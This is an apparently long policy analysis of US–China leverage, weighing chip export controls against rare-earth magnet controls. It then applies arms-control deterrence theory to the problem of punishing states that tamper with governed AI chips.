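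Baldwin, a trade economist at the business school IMD, concludes that China had escalation dominance on tariffs because it could bear lost exports for longer than Trump could bear the harm to his own voters. The evidence supports him on tariffs but much less on chips, because a ban on selling AI chips to China does not cause shortages in American stores. Bessent and Posen were both arguing mainly about tariffs, so Posen's success as a forecaster does not show that China would win a contest between US chip controls and Chinese magnet controls.

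### The argument that chip controls will last longer

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) deals directly with export controls. Camba, a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues that America's leverage would have lasted longer if both sides had used their chokepoints to the limit in 2025.

Camba first compares how easily each side could replace what the other withholds. A shortage of rare earths raises their price, which makes new mines and refineries profitable and prompts governments to pay for them. The ore exists outside China, and Western chemists developed the main separation processes decades ago. Advanced chips are harder to replace because the best ones keep improving. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of leading American computing systems doubles about every nine months, so a Chinese company that copies today's chip is still behind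 when it finishes.

Camba considers American chip controls more precise than a rare-earth ban. They can specify the speed of a chip or of the connections between chips, restricting the most powerful chips while allowing weaker ones. A rare-earth ban, in his view, also raises costs for Chinese manufacturers. He argues that each ban encourages investment in alternative supplies, whereas Chinese purchases of permitted American chips fund the research that keeps the United States ahead. He adds that pollution and rising labour costs are eroding China's price advantage in refining, while deep capital markets sustain the American lead.

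Camba's argument about research spending doesn't fit the contest he describes, because a total chip ban would end the revenue American companies earn from Chinese buyers. More basically, the side whose leverage lasts longer can still lose. If it concedes in the third month, it gets no benefit from controls that would have hurt its opponent more in the third year. Camba accepts that rare-earth leverage is strongest at the start, and that Beijing used it to obtain a pause in the affiliates rule.

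A broader argument for American dominance compares whole economies. In *Command of Commerce*, the former Treasury official Ben Vagle and the political scientist Stephen Brooks model a sudden break between China and the West over Taiwan. Bunzel reports that, across their six scenarios, China loses 15.4 to 50.8 per cent of its GDP in the short run and the United States loses 2.8 to 7.6 per cent. China's loss is 4.7 to 11.1 times as large, depending on the scenario. Vagle and Brooks attribute the gap to who earns the profits. American firms make 55 per cent of the world's high-technology profits and Chinese firms 6.1 per cent, and foreign companies operating in China produce much of what the country exports in these industries.

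The model covers a far more violent break than a dispute over chip rules. Bunzel also thinks Vagle and Brooks underestimate the risk from rare earths. They point out that the industry is worth only about $6 billion and could be rebuilt elsewhere, but he objects that most mines take at least a decade to start producing.

### The argument that minerals are stronger

Baldwin extends the argument for China's escalation dominance beyond tariffs. Like Fishman, he stresses how little China loses by withholding magnets. He argues that chips have substitutes and alternative suppliers, and that Chinese industry kept advancing through years of American restrictions. He quotes an industry executive who expects that building a robust supply chain without China will take 10 to 15 years. He also points to the Busan settlement, after which American tariffs had fallen by more than Chinese ones and the core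 of China's export licensing was still in place.

Fishman similarly wrote in TIME's *How to Win the Economic War with China* (2025) that Beijing had gained the upper hand after the 145 per cent tariffs. He treated this as reversible and urged Washington to use the truce to reverse it.

Bunzel writes that members of the administration "may admit" in private that China has economic escalation dominance for now. He names no official and describes no conversation, so this is a guess, not a documented admission. Such an admission by American officials would be some of the best evidence for China's dominance, because escalation dominance in the strict sense requires both sides to recognise it. Bunzel himself concludes that the United States has escalation dominance if it works with its allies and accepts some losses.

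Baldwin's account also gives little weight to the controls that Washington kept. The equipment and memory controls of December 2024 stayed in place through every round, including those in which China used or threatened its strongest mineral controls. If China could make the United States do worse at every rung, it is hard to see why it did not get the controls that hurt it most removed. It may have tried and failed, or it may have preferred not to test the limits of its leverage.

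### The argument that neither side dominates

In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman return to their theory of hubs and chokepoints. They treat the US–China framework deal of June 2025 as the true start of the age of weaponized interdependence, because the United States was now learning what it is like to have interdependence used against it.

That account implies mutual vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out dominance, because two states can each hold a chokepoint while one still does better at every level of escalation. In a blog post that Sumner quotes, the China analyst Kyle Chan wrote that neither side has escalation dominance because both "have already gone far beyond trade measures". He wrote that each side nevertheless believed it was ahead, and he thought this confidence encouraged recklessness.

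Chan's reason needs the further premise that the advantage shifts from one side to the other as they escalate, or that nobody can tell who would have it at higher levels. In the three-rung example, the advantage shifted twice. Whether it shifts in reality depends on how fast each country can replace what it lacks, how much its own measures hurt it, how long its government can bear the losses, and whether it can take the next step alone.

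### How fast the United States can replace magnets

Countries outside China are making progress in refining rare earths, but from a very small base, since China's share was 91 per cent in 2024. The IEA found that refining became more concentrated for most minerals in 2025, with rare earths the notable exception.

Shanghai Metals Market's *Non-China Sintered NdFeB Capacity Map* lists plants outside China that make sintered neodymium magnets, the strong type used in car motors. In September 2026 these plants had a nominal capacity of about 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year. They make much less than that because new plants take time to reach full quality and car makers take time to approve their magnets. China exported magnets at a rate of about 63,000 tonnes a year from January to August. Even at full output, the plants outside China could replace less than a quarter of those exports, and most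 of their magnets presumably have buyers already.

The largest American project, by MP Materials, should raise that company's magnet capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2028. The Chinese company JL Mag plans to add as much as 20,000 tonnes at a single site by the same year, according to The Business Times' *World's top rare-earth magnet maker gives Xi leverage over US*. JL Mag already has more than ten times the capacity of its nearest American competitor. It is also moving from plain magnets into finished robot parts, which new producers elsewhere will then have to learn to make. Camba's argument that a competitor must chase a moving target therefore applies to magnets as well as chips.

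The IEA calculates in *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* that by 2035 planned refining in diversified rare-earth supply chains will handle only about two-thirds of the expected mine output, and planned magnet production only a third. It also expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by 50 per cent. In *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply*, Gibson (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm IDTechEx that China's share of magnet capacity will not fall to 75 per cent until 2037. Even that decline would greatly reduce the harm China could do by cutting off supplies. By Clayton and colleagues' formula for ordinary goods, a cut-off could then raise a buyer's costs for those supplies by 32 per cent, down from 82 per cent.

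Investors also face the risk that China will sell more. A magnet plant outside China has higher costs, so it may go bankrupt if Chinese magnets become plentiful again before it has secured long-term contracts. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* names limited financing and volatile prices as the main obstacles to new projects. The United States has responded with guaranteed minimum prices and a programme called Project Vault, and Gibson counts $7 billion of investment in the country. A truce that keeps Chinese magnets available gives these projects time but weakens their business case.

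Camba uses Japan to show how quickly a target can adapt. After a dispute with China in 2010, when rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, the Japanese government paid for new suppliers and permanent capacity. Yet in 2025 Suzuki had to stop building its Swift in Japan for lack of Chinese rare-earth parts. Japan's efforts may well have limited the damage, but the example suggests that even a rich, motivated country needs much longer than an electoral term to adapt.

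Stocks can cover part of the wait. Camba reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency holds enough rare-earth oxides and alloys for several months of selected defence production. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars. As foreign buyers built inventories, China exported 6,165 tonnes of magnets in September 2026, the most in any month that year, according to Polaris Market Research's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnets Market to Reach USD 39.23 Billion by 2034* (2026). That was about 930 tonnes above the January to August average. If buyers stored all of the extra, they added five or six days of China's normal exports to their stocks.

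### How fast China can replace chips

Chinese companies are quickly replacing American chips, measured by the number of units. The data firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier (*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, The Standard). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia's share was 34 per cent, and Huawei and four other Chinese suppliers together had 47 per cent. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

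A count of chips does not measure computing power. Shipments of graphics processors, which most companies use to train models, fell by 26 per cent, while shipments of other AI chips, including some designed only to run trained models, rose by nearly 80 per cent. China is therefore probably closer to replacing American chips for running models than for training them. IDC could not say whether its figures included smuggled chips. Baldwin is right that workarounds exist, but smuggling was a small one. Camba cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, between 6 and 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity.

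Chinese chips also remained worse than Nvidia's H200, an American chip already two generations old. In November 2026 the H200 still had capabilities that Chinese chips had yet to match, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) attribute its advantage over Huawei's chips to more mature software, better networking of large clusters and more work per unit of electricity. They add that the gap narrows when Chinese engineers tune a whole system closely. Prices suggest that buyers care about the difference. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

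The H200 case is the closest thing to an experiment on Chinese substitution. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters hoped that access to good American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rules would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They predicted that Beijing would use the imports as a temporary bridge while domestic production grew.

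Beijing let in even fewer chips than a stopgap would require. Officials reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. In July the American official responsible for export controls told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, nearly as many chips as Nvidia had shipped to China in the first half of the year.

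The H200 sales therefore did not restore China's dependence or visibly slow its substitution. Because most of the chips never arrived, it is unclear what a million imported chips would have done to Huawei's sales. But Beijing was willing to leave its own companies short of computing power to reduce a future vulnerability. This complicates Baldwin's suggestion that Washington was giving way to Chinese pressure when it relaxed its chip controls, since Beijing made very little use of the access it was given.

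Chinese companies still want American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker, permitted Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Those orders exceed the 2 million AI chips of all makes shipped in China in the first half of 2026. They support Camba's claim that permitted sales keep Chinese firms using American hardware, at least until their government stops them.

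### The cost of acting and the ability to bear it

Camba argues that withholding rare earths costs China more than its small export earnings suggest, because Chinese magnet and motor makers use the same materials. He notes that the Chinese price of the main magnet oxide rose by about 40 per cent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. But an export ban normally leaves more material at home, and the fivefold gap between European and Chinese prices for dysprosium and terbium suggests that China's restrictions had this effect. Hoarding could still push up domestic prices for a time.

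The United States also loses little money at present by withholding AI chips, because it has few such sales left to lose. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* attributes Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the quarter to October to licensed chips of the H200's generation, which the company no longer ships there. This conflicts with Eastland's account, used earlier to estimate the cost of a ban, which attributed the same sum to less advanced chips that Nvidia was still selling. If Financial Express is right, a further ban would cost Nvidia less than that estimate, and China would have less to fear from it. The United States stands to lose more in the future. Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion and says that export controls have handed it to Huawei.

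Steps higher on the escalation ladder would do more harm to the United States. Bunzel suggests financial sanctions as a response to a severe rare-earth cut-off, since China holds about $10 trillion in foreign assets. He accepts that the sanctions would also hurt American companies and consumers, and proposes compensating those who lose most.

Much of the debate about endurance rests on claims about national character. Sumner argues that Chinese people are more used to hardship, citing an idiom about "eating bitterness", and that the tariffs united them behind Xi and divided Americans. TIME's *Why China Can’t Win a Trade War* replies that the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on raising living standards, and that more than half of Chinese people are overweight, which does not suggest an ascetic population. Both arguments are hard to use to predict whether a government will hold out for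 three months or nine.

Preparation is a better guide to who holds escalation dominance. Analysts at China Leadership Monitor conclude from official messages and countermeasures that Chinese leaders most likely had a comprehensive plan before the 2025 trade war, and that long-term resilience at home was one of its guiding principles. But Bunzel cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China's economy grew by only 2.5 to 3 per cent in 2025, not the official 5.2 per cent. A government facing slow growth and high unemployment has less room to absorb another shock.

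Endurance also depends on who bears the losses, which varies with the weapon. In the tariff war, the losses fell on American shoppers, retailers and factory workers, who vote. Chinese AI companies bear most of the losses from a chip shortage, and the chips held in Hong Kong show how far Beijing will go in imposing those losses on them. A magnet shortage, like the tariffs, visibly hurts American workers. This gives China an advantage in a contest of chips against magnets, though a smaller one than it had over tariffs, because far fewer households would notice a shortage of magnets than one of toys and clothes.

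### Who can take the next step alone

Beijing can bring its suspended rare-earth controls into force without anyone's consent. Washington could act alone to impose financial sanctions and stop most sales of chip-design software, but it depends on allies to restrict chip-making equipment. Camba's figure of about 90 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment covers American and allied firms together, and he concedes that the controls depend on allied coordination.

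Allies also affect how long each side could endure losses. Vagle and Brooks estimate that if the United States broke with China without its allies, its short-run loss would be 70 per cent of China's. If each government concedes when its losses reach some limit, China would outlast the United States in that case only if it could tolerate about 1.4 times as large a loss relative to GDP. If the allies joined the break, China would need to tolerate 4.7 to 11.1 times as large a loss. Many people would find the first condition plausible and few the second, so the case for American dominance over the whole escalation ladder depends heavily on other governments.

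Those governments have reasons to hesitate. Bunzel says that American tariffs and disputes over Greenland and Iran have strained the alliance. According to Global Trade Review, the IEA estimates that China's rare-earth controls could reduce economic activity in the United States and Europe by $3 trillion, so a European government that joined an American measure would expose its own industry. Chinese pressure could also draw the allies together. Camba says that the G7 and other groups have begun to pool mineral stocks and share data, and Bunzel wants Western countries to promise each other aid against economic coercion. They have not yet had to keep such a promise through anything as costly as a long magnet shortage.

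### Three months or five years

Because magnet shortages hurt sooner than chip shortages, the length of a contest can decide it, as an invented example shows. The chip state has *w* months of magnets in stock and then loses 4 units a month. The mineral state's monthly loss from missing chips starts at zero and grows by 0.2 each month. After *t* months, once the stock has run out, their total losses are

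chip state: 4(*t* − *w*)

mineral state: 0.1*t*².

With two months of stock, the chip state has lost 4 units after three months and the mineral state has lost 0.9. After five years, the chip state has lost 232 units and the mineral state 360. The mineral state has the smaller total loss for most of the first three years, and the chip state has the smaller total from about month 38.

The later advantage helps a government only if it can hold out long enough to gain it. If each state concedes after losing 40 units, the chip state gives up after 12 months, while the mineral state could last 20. With a year's stock, like the one Hyundai and Kia hold, the chip state would last 22 months and win. But if the mineral state's own chips also improved enough to halve the growth of its losses, it could last 28 months and would win instead. Stockpiles and Chinese chip factories may therefore decide the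 result long before new magnet factories do.

The United States and China are in a long contest and a series of short ones at the same time. Washington has kept its core equipment controls for years, as Camba's argument requires, but has retreated from newer measures when a magnet shortage threatened. On this evidence, China has the advantage in a contest of a few months, at least when the United States acts without allies. The United States plausibly has the advantage in a five-year contest, though that advantage shrinks as Huawei's output and quality improve. Neither advantage amounts to escalation dominance in the strict sense.

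The truce gives both sides time to reduce their weaknesses. Measured by volume, China seems to be making faster progress so far, since Huawei's shipments rose by as much as 90 per cent in a year, while the magnet plants outside China remain small compared with one Chinese company's expansion. However, volume may overstate China's progress if its best chips stay a generation or more behind.

### Evidence against each claim

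The claims are specific enough for events to count against them, and one event already has.

| Claim | Subject | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip state dominates (Bessent) | Tariffs | China matches each increase until Washington cuts its own rates, as happened in 2025 |
| The chip state's leverage lasts longer (Camba) | Export controls over years | Chinese firms stop paying extra for American chips, or Washington drops its equipment controls to obtain magnets |
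| The mineral state dominates (Posen) | Tariffs | China makes large concessions under a new tariff, although it could still withhold goods |
| The mineral state dominates (Baldwin) | Export controls | Washington keeps a major chip control through months of severe magnet shortage |
| Neither side dominates (Chan) | Tariffs and export controls | One side repeatedly concedes at higher and higher rungs, and both had expected it to |

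China's restraint after the remote-access rule is weak evidence against Baldwin's view. The rule gave a state sure of winning an obvious opportunity to act, but Beijing had other reasons to wait. The expiry of the truce on 10 January 2027 could provide a stronger test. If China then restricted magnets severely and Washington kept the rule for six months, the claim that minerals dominate would be much harder to defend. If Washington suspended the rule within weeks, Camba could still be right about the long run, but American officials would have little reason to expect to hold out long enough to benefit.

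## Why a threat to punish tampering may not be believed

If neither side holds escalation dominance, neither can count on a punishment to end the dispute. In the imagined case of the broken seals, country A might stop selling chips to country B and then run short of magnets long before B ran short of chips. B can work this out before it opens any machines, so it may not believe A's threat. Arms control specialists have discussed this kind of problem since the early 1960s.

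### Iklé's question

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that the arms control debate was mostly about how to detect violations. He thought governments also had to ask how they would respond to one, because the response decides whether the violator gains in the end. A state that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". B, for example, could discourage a response by opening a review of magnet exports, circumvent it by buying smuggled chips, or absorb it by running the chips it already has. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had made the same argument in a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

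Iklé doubted that a democracy would respond to a violation, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He thought the injured government might have long-term policies that seemed "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". It would need evidence that the public found authoritative and impartial, and the public would soon forget the offence. Some citizens would oppose any military response for fear of nuclear war. The violator could also exploit the weaknesses of the international organisations meant to keep up the pressure.

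Iklé also saw that restoring the earlier situation would not deter anyone, because the cheat would see such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose cheating is worth 6 if nobody notices, and nothing if the other side notices and catches up. Even with an 80 per cent chance of detection, the average gain is 1.2, so cheating is still worthwhile. With governed chips, A would merely restore the earlier situation by fitting new seals or adding enough computing power to cancel B's advantage. Iklé wanted responses that left the violator worse off, but warned that they required a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country spent more on defence and risked sharper military competition. In a chip dispute, A would sacrifice chip sales and its supply of magnets.

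Leaders who negotiated an agreement have another reason to ignore violations. According to *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, a Wall Street Journal commentary by a participant in Reagan administration meetings on Soviet violations, they don't want to admit that they oversold the agreement to voters. If they can't ignore a violation, they typically call the evidence inconclusive, and if the evidence is conclusive, they play down the offence. A government that had approved large chip sales, and chip companies that had profited from them, would have similar motives. Better seals would not remove these motives. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observes that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", whereas political progress can reverse almost overnight.

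### The argument and its two conditions

Applied to a target with counter-leverage, Iklé's worry becomes a short argument:

1. Once B has tampered, punishing it costs A something.
2. B's counter-leverage raises that cost.
3. B knows this.
4. B therefore thinks punishment less likely, and the threat deters it less.

Two simple conditions help to test these steps. The numbers that follow are invented and measure no real country. A will punish B if

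*D* ≥ *K* + *r* × *R*,

where *D* is the value to A of punishing, *K* the direct cost of doing so (such as lost chip sales), *r* the chance that B retaliates, and *R* what A loses if it does. Let *D* be 10, *K* 2 and *R* 12. If A thinks B is as likely to retaliate as not, the expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, and A punishes. If A puts the chance of retaliation at 0.9, the expected cost is 12.8, and A lets the matter drop. The balance tips when *r* reaches two in three.

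B is deterred if

*p* × *c* × *L* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance that A detects the tampering, *c* the chance that punishment follows, *L* the loss it brings and *G* the gain from tampering. This is the condition used earlier for the broken seals, with new letters for the two probabilities. If *G* is 6, *p* is 0.8 and *L* is 15, the expected loss is 12 × *c*, so B holds back only if it puts the chance of punishment at 0.5 or more. If it puts that chance at 0.3, even flawless inspectors can't deter it, because the expected loss is then 4.5 at most.

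The condition assumes that B keeps its gain after A punishes it. If the punishment also removed the gain, perhaps because A recovered the altered chips before B used them, B would stand to lose 21 instead of 15, and a *c* of about 0.36 would be enough. Real governments may also care more about the worst outcome than the average. A minister who would lose office if car factories closed may refuse even a one-in-three risk of a magnet cut-off.

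*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) derives a similar condition by comparing what an inspected state could expect from cheating with what it could expect from complying. It combines detection and response in a single probability, on the assumption that a cheat would care little about evidence that led to no response. Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation can deter detectable attacks, which amounts to setting *c* close to 1.

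### What the target can know

B can roughly estimate *K* and *R* from trade statistics, but *D* is harder to estimate because it depends on how much A's leaders fear tampering and how much they care about being taken seriously. If B knew every number exactly, *c* would be either 0 or 1, since B could calculate whether A would act. B may also overestimate the leverage its magnets give it. It would then tamper, expecting A to hold back, and A would punish it.

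A can try to use this uncertainty. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that a government can gain some credibility by seeming a little impulsive, or by working with an impulsive ally. He mentions serious proposals to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, on the grounds that Soviet leaders thought Germans less reluctant than Americans to use them early in a war. If A's president had a reputation for rash decisions, B might similarly doubt that the loss of magnets would restrain him. But B has less reason to comply if it thinks he might punish it whether or not it tampers.

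### What past violators expected

There is no punished case of chip tampering to study, so the closest record comes from arms control. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet Union under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea. Fear of detection and a response had some effect on Weimar Germany and Iraq, but it did not prevent the violations in any case.

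The Soviet case shows most clearly that a country may break a rule even when it expects to be caught. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edges of each country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to defend the whole country against missiles. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and not facing outward. When the treaty was signed, experts had thought such a violation very unlikely, because the other side was almost certain to detect it. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders built the radar anyway because they expected a response they could accept. In the terms used here, *p* was close to 1, but the Soviet leaders thought *c* or *L* was low.

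Koch and colleagues count the case as their only success, because two American presidents insisted for over six years that the radar be removed, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989 to destroy it. The Wall Street Journal commentary counts it as a failure of enforcement, because Reagan concluded that he could do nothing useful except complain, and the United States went on observing the treaty. Both readings can be right, since American persistence may well have helped to remove the radar but imposed no penalty large enough to discourage the next violator. Koch and colleagues also concede that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without the change of leadership. Roberts likewise found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime.

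Koch and colleagues suggest that the most important factor may be which side cares more. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles. Within a few years of the Gulf War, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq. Neither Germany nor Iraq had leverage over its opponents' industries comparable to what China has through magnets. Enforcement weakened even though both countries had much less to withhold, so China's leverage would add to an existing problem.

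Democracies do sometimes punish severely. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, partly because it would not account for its banned weapons, and later found that Iraq had already destroyed nearly all of them.

These four cases can't show how often threats succeed, because Koch and colleagues chose only agreements that someone had violated. They acknowledge this but reply that agreements nobody violated are rare. The record on detection is more encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though weaker systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. There may have been few attempts because deterrence worked, or because most of the states had no wish to cheat.

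Some doubt that inspections or penalties can do much against a hostile state. The National Institute for Public Policy, which also published Koch and colleagues' study, said in a 2026 publication that America's rivals pursue hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages. If that is right, *G* will often be large. But even a hostile state can decide that a particular gain isn't worth a year without new chips.

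### Whether the target would retaliate

Withholding magnets would hurt B too, so its threat to retaliate has to be credible as well. Suppose retaliation would cost B 3 in lost sales and in customers who find other suppliers, and would give it a 50 per cent chance of getting the chip ban lifted. Since the ban costs B 15, that chance is worth 7.5. Retaliation might also provoke A to go further, for instance by cutting off chip-making equipment, at a cost to B of 20. B should then retaliate only if it puts the risk of this further step below

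(7.5 − 3) / 20 = 22.5 per cent.

A can therefore reduce the chance of retaliation by showing that it is ready to go further. If A had escalation dominance in the strict sense, B would normally not retaliate, so *r* would be close to zero and A would lose little more than *K*. Without dominance, *r* is higher, but not necessarily close to 1. Beijing responded to one American chip control with a mineral ban the next day and to another with at least two weeks of protests, so even the same government's reactions are hard to predict.

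B can also choose milder retaliation, which A will find easier to believe. Slowing export licences would do B little harm, and B could blame the delay on paperwork. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B will slow its licences, and that A would lose 4 if it did. A's expected loss is 3.6, the same as from a 30 per cent chance of a full cut-off that would lose it 12. In either case A's total expected loss from punishing B would be 5.6, and with *D* at 10 A would go ahead. B may therefore struggle to find a threat that is both believable and severe enough to stop A.

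B gains an advantage if it acts before A has decided whether to punish it. When B's trade ministry opens a "review" of magnet exports, B has not yet lost any sales, and the ministry can close the review if A drops the matter. A then has to consider the possible loss of magnets before it imposes a chip ban. If A imposes the ban anyway, B's ministers must choose between an expensive export cut-off and an embarrassing retreat. They may choose the cut-off to preserve their reputation, even if the chip ban alone would not have justified it.

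### A reputation for acting

A's reputation can raise *D* in a similar way. Suppose A sells governed chips to five other states, and letting B off would make each of them 20 percentage points more likely to tamper. If A loses 5 each time one of them tampers, punishing B saves A another 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5, which raises *D* from 10 to 15. A would now punish B even with a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, because its expected loss from doing so, 12.8, is less than 15.

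Roberts made a similar argument in 2001 about Iraq and North Korea. He feared that if the major powers failed to restore compliance in both countries, other states would regard arms control as "nothing more than a paper tiger". He thought unusual circumstances might explain one failure but not two. If A's leaders reason this way, they may excuse the first offender and punish only the second, because the first lapse harms their reputation less than a second would.

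What other states learn from A's treatment of B also depends on how closely they resemble B. A buyer without magnets or gallium has no reason to expect the leniency that A showed to a state with both. A could build a reputation for firmness by punishing weak states, but B would learn little from that about how A would treat it. Reputation is therefore most valuable to A when several buyers have counter-leverage, but A then also risks retaliation from more than one of them over the years.

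Announcing a threat can make backing down more damaging for a government. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations and possible responses in advance, and letting others know that this planning is under way. They also warn against setting red lines the government is not prepared to enforce. If A announces a penalty and then accepts the contractor story, B and the other buyers will learn more about A's weakness than if A had never made the threat.

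### When the danger exceeds the trade loss

*D* may be far larger than any trade loss if tampering could contribute to an AI catastrophe. Suppose a magnet cut-off would cost A $60 billion and a catastrophe would cost it $60 trillion. A should then punish B, even if the cut-off were certain to follow, as long as doing so would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that took such risks seriously might ignore its trade losses, and B would have to allow for that.

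However, *D* measures how much the punishment changes the danger, which may be much less than the danger itself. If tampering raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and a chip ban removes only a tenth of that increase, the ban just breaks even. If B responded by expelling the inspectors and altering the rest of its chips, the ban could make A less safe. Governments also disagree about how great the danger is. B will judge A's resolve by what A's leaders appear to believe, whatever independent experts say.

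High stakes can increase the target's gain as well. With *p* at 0.8 and *L* at 15, a threat can't deter B from tampering if B's gain is above 12, even if B is certain that punishment will follow detection. A state that expected a secret training project to give it a decisive military lead might value the project at far more than 12. If B feared that it might lose control of the project, the gain would shrink, because an accident would harm B too.

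### Penalties that come too late

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, raises the more basic objection that penalties after the fact may not be enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe could make later enforcement pointless. The memo calls for chips whose safeguards nobody can bypass, even with sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. In one possible design, a wire mesh or a radio signal detects an intrusion into the enclosure, and a charge of nanothermite, a fast-burning metallic mixture, destroys the chip. The mechanism would have its own power supply, so cutting the outside power could not defeat it.

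The objection is partly about timing. If A's inspectors visit once a year on a random day, and a forbidden training run takes three months, they have only a one-in-four chance of arriving before it ends. They may find the broken seals only after B has trained the model and can copy it to other machines. Late detection can still deter B, because B can expect punishment even if it comes too late to undo the harm, but to prevent the harm itself, A has to catch B in time.

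Late punishment fails to deter in two situations. In the first, B expects success to make it too powerful for A to punish, so *L* would be close to zero once B succeeded. In the second, B's leaders cause a catastrophe by accident, without wanting or expecting one. Threatening to punish them for the catastrophe would not influence them, because they don't expect it, but threatening to punish the tampering still could, because they know whether they are tampering.

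Reliable prevention would avoid these difficulties. The memo expressed hope that concentrated research could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The first enclosures are unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, but imperfect prevention can still help a weak threat deter B. If only a quarter of B's attempts succeeded, its expected gain would fall from 6 to 1.5, before counting the chips destroyed in failed attempts. B would then hold back even if it put the chance of punishment at just 0.125.

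The memo also lists as an advantage that such chips might need no central register, location checks or human inspections. Going without these could be a mistake unless the chips' protection is nearly perfect. If B found a way around it, nobody would be looking for the altered chips, and A could neither prevent tampering nor usefully threaten to punish it.

### Small and ambiguous violations

A target that expects punishment for a large violation can split it into small ones. Suppose B tampers in six stages, each worth 1 to B, and punishing any one stage is worth a sixth of 10, or about 1.7, to A. This is less than *K*, the 2 that A would lose in direct costs, so A would let each stage pass even if B had no magnets. By the end, B would have gained 6, the same as from tampering all at once. Small violations are also harder to detect, because random inspections will probably miss a handful of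 altered chips.

A can partly counter this by keeping a running total of the offences and announcing that it will respond to all of them together. It would then treat the sixth stage as evidence of a campaign that punishment might stop. This takes patience, since A would have to impose a heavy penalty when the latest offence is small, perhaps years after the first one.

Lippitz and Strait note that a state may also commit a small violation to test its opponent's monitoring and willingness to respond. If A ignores the test, B learns something about *c* at little risk and can tamper more boldly the next time. Lippitz and Strait still counted deterrence as effective if it prevented militarily significant cheating. That standard suits governed chips less well than missiles, because a few extra missiles seldom change the balance, while a single altered chip might be enough to let a powerful model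 out.

Ambiguity makes punishment less likely even after inspectors find signs of tampering. Lippitz and Strait point out that apparent cheating can result from technical confusion or insubordination, and B offers this kind of explanation when it blames a careless contractor. Schelling compares threatening someone who can't control himself to threatening an untrained puppy. If B's government doesn't control its contractors, A's threat can't prevent the breakage directly, though it may persuade B to supervise them. If B does control them, the story gives A an excuse not to act.

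Officials who want to avoid a confrontation can usually find such an excuse. According to the Wall Street Journal commentary, some of Reagan's officials argued that the United States should not call the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation until the Soviets turned it on. Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that technical and legal trivia had diverted the debate on Soviet violations from America's military position. Allies can behave the same way. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Other governments, he adds, may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing someone.

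Punishing on weaker evidence would raise *c*, but it would also lead A to punish some states that had complied. Lippitz and Strait showed that this weakens deterrence, because a state that may suffer anyway has less to lose by cheating. If *f* is the chance that A punishes B although B has complied, and the punishment costs B the same in both cases, the condition becomes

(*p* × *c* − *f*) × *L* ≥ *G*.

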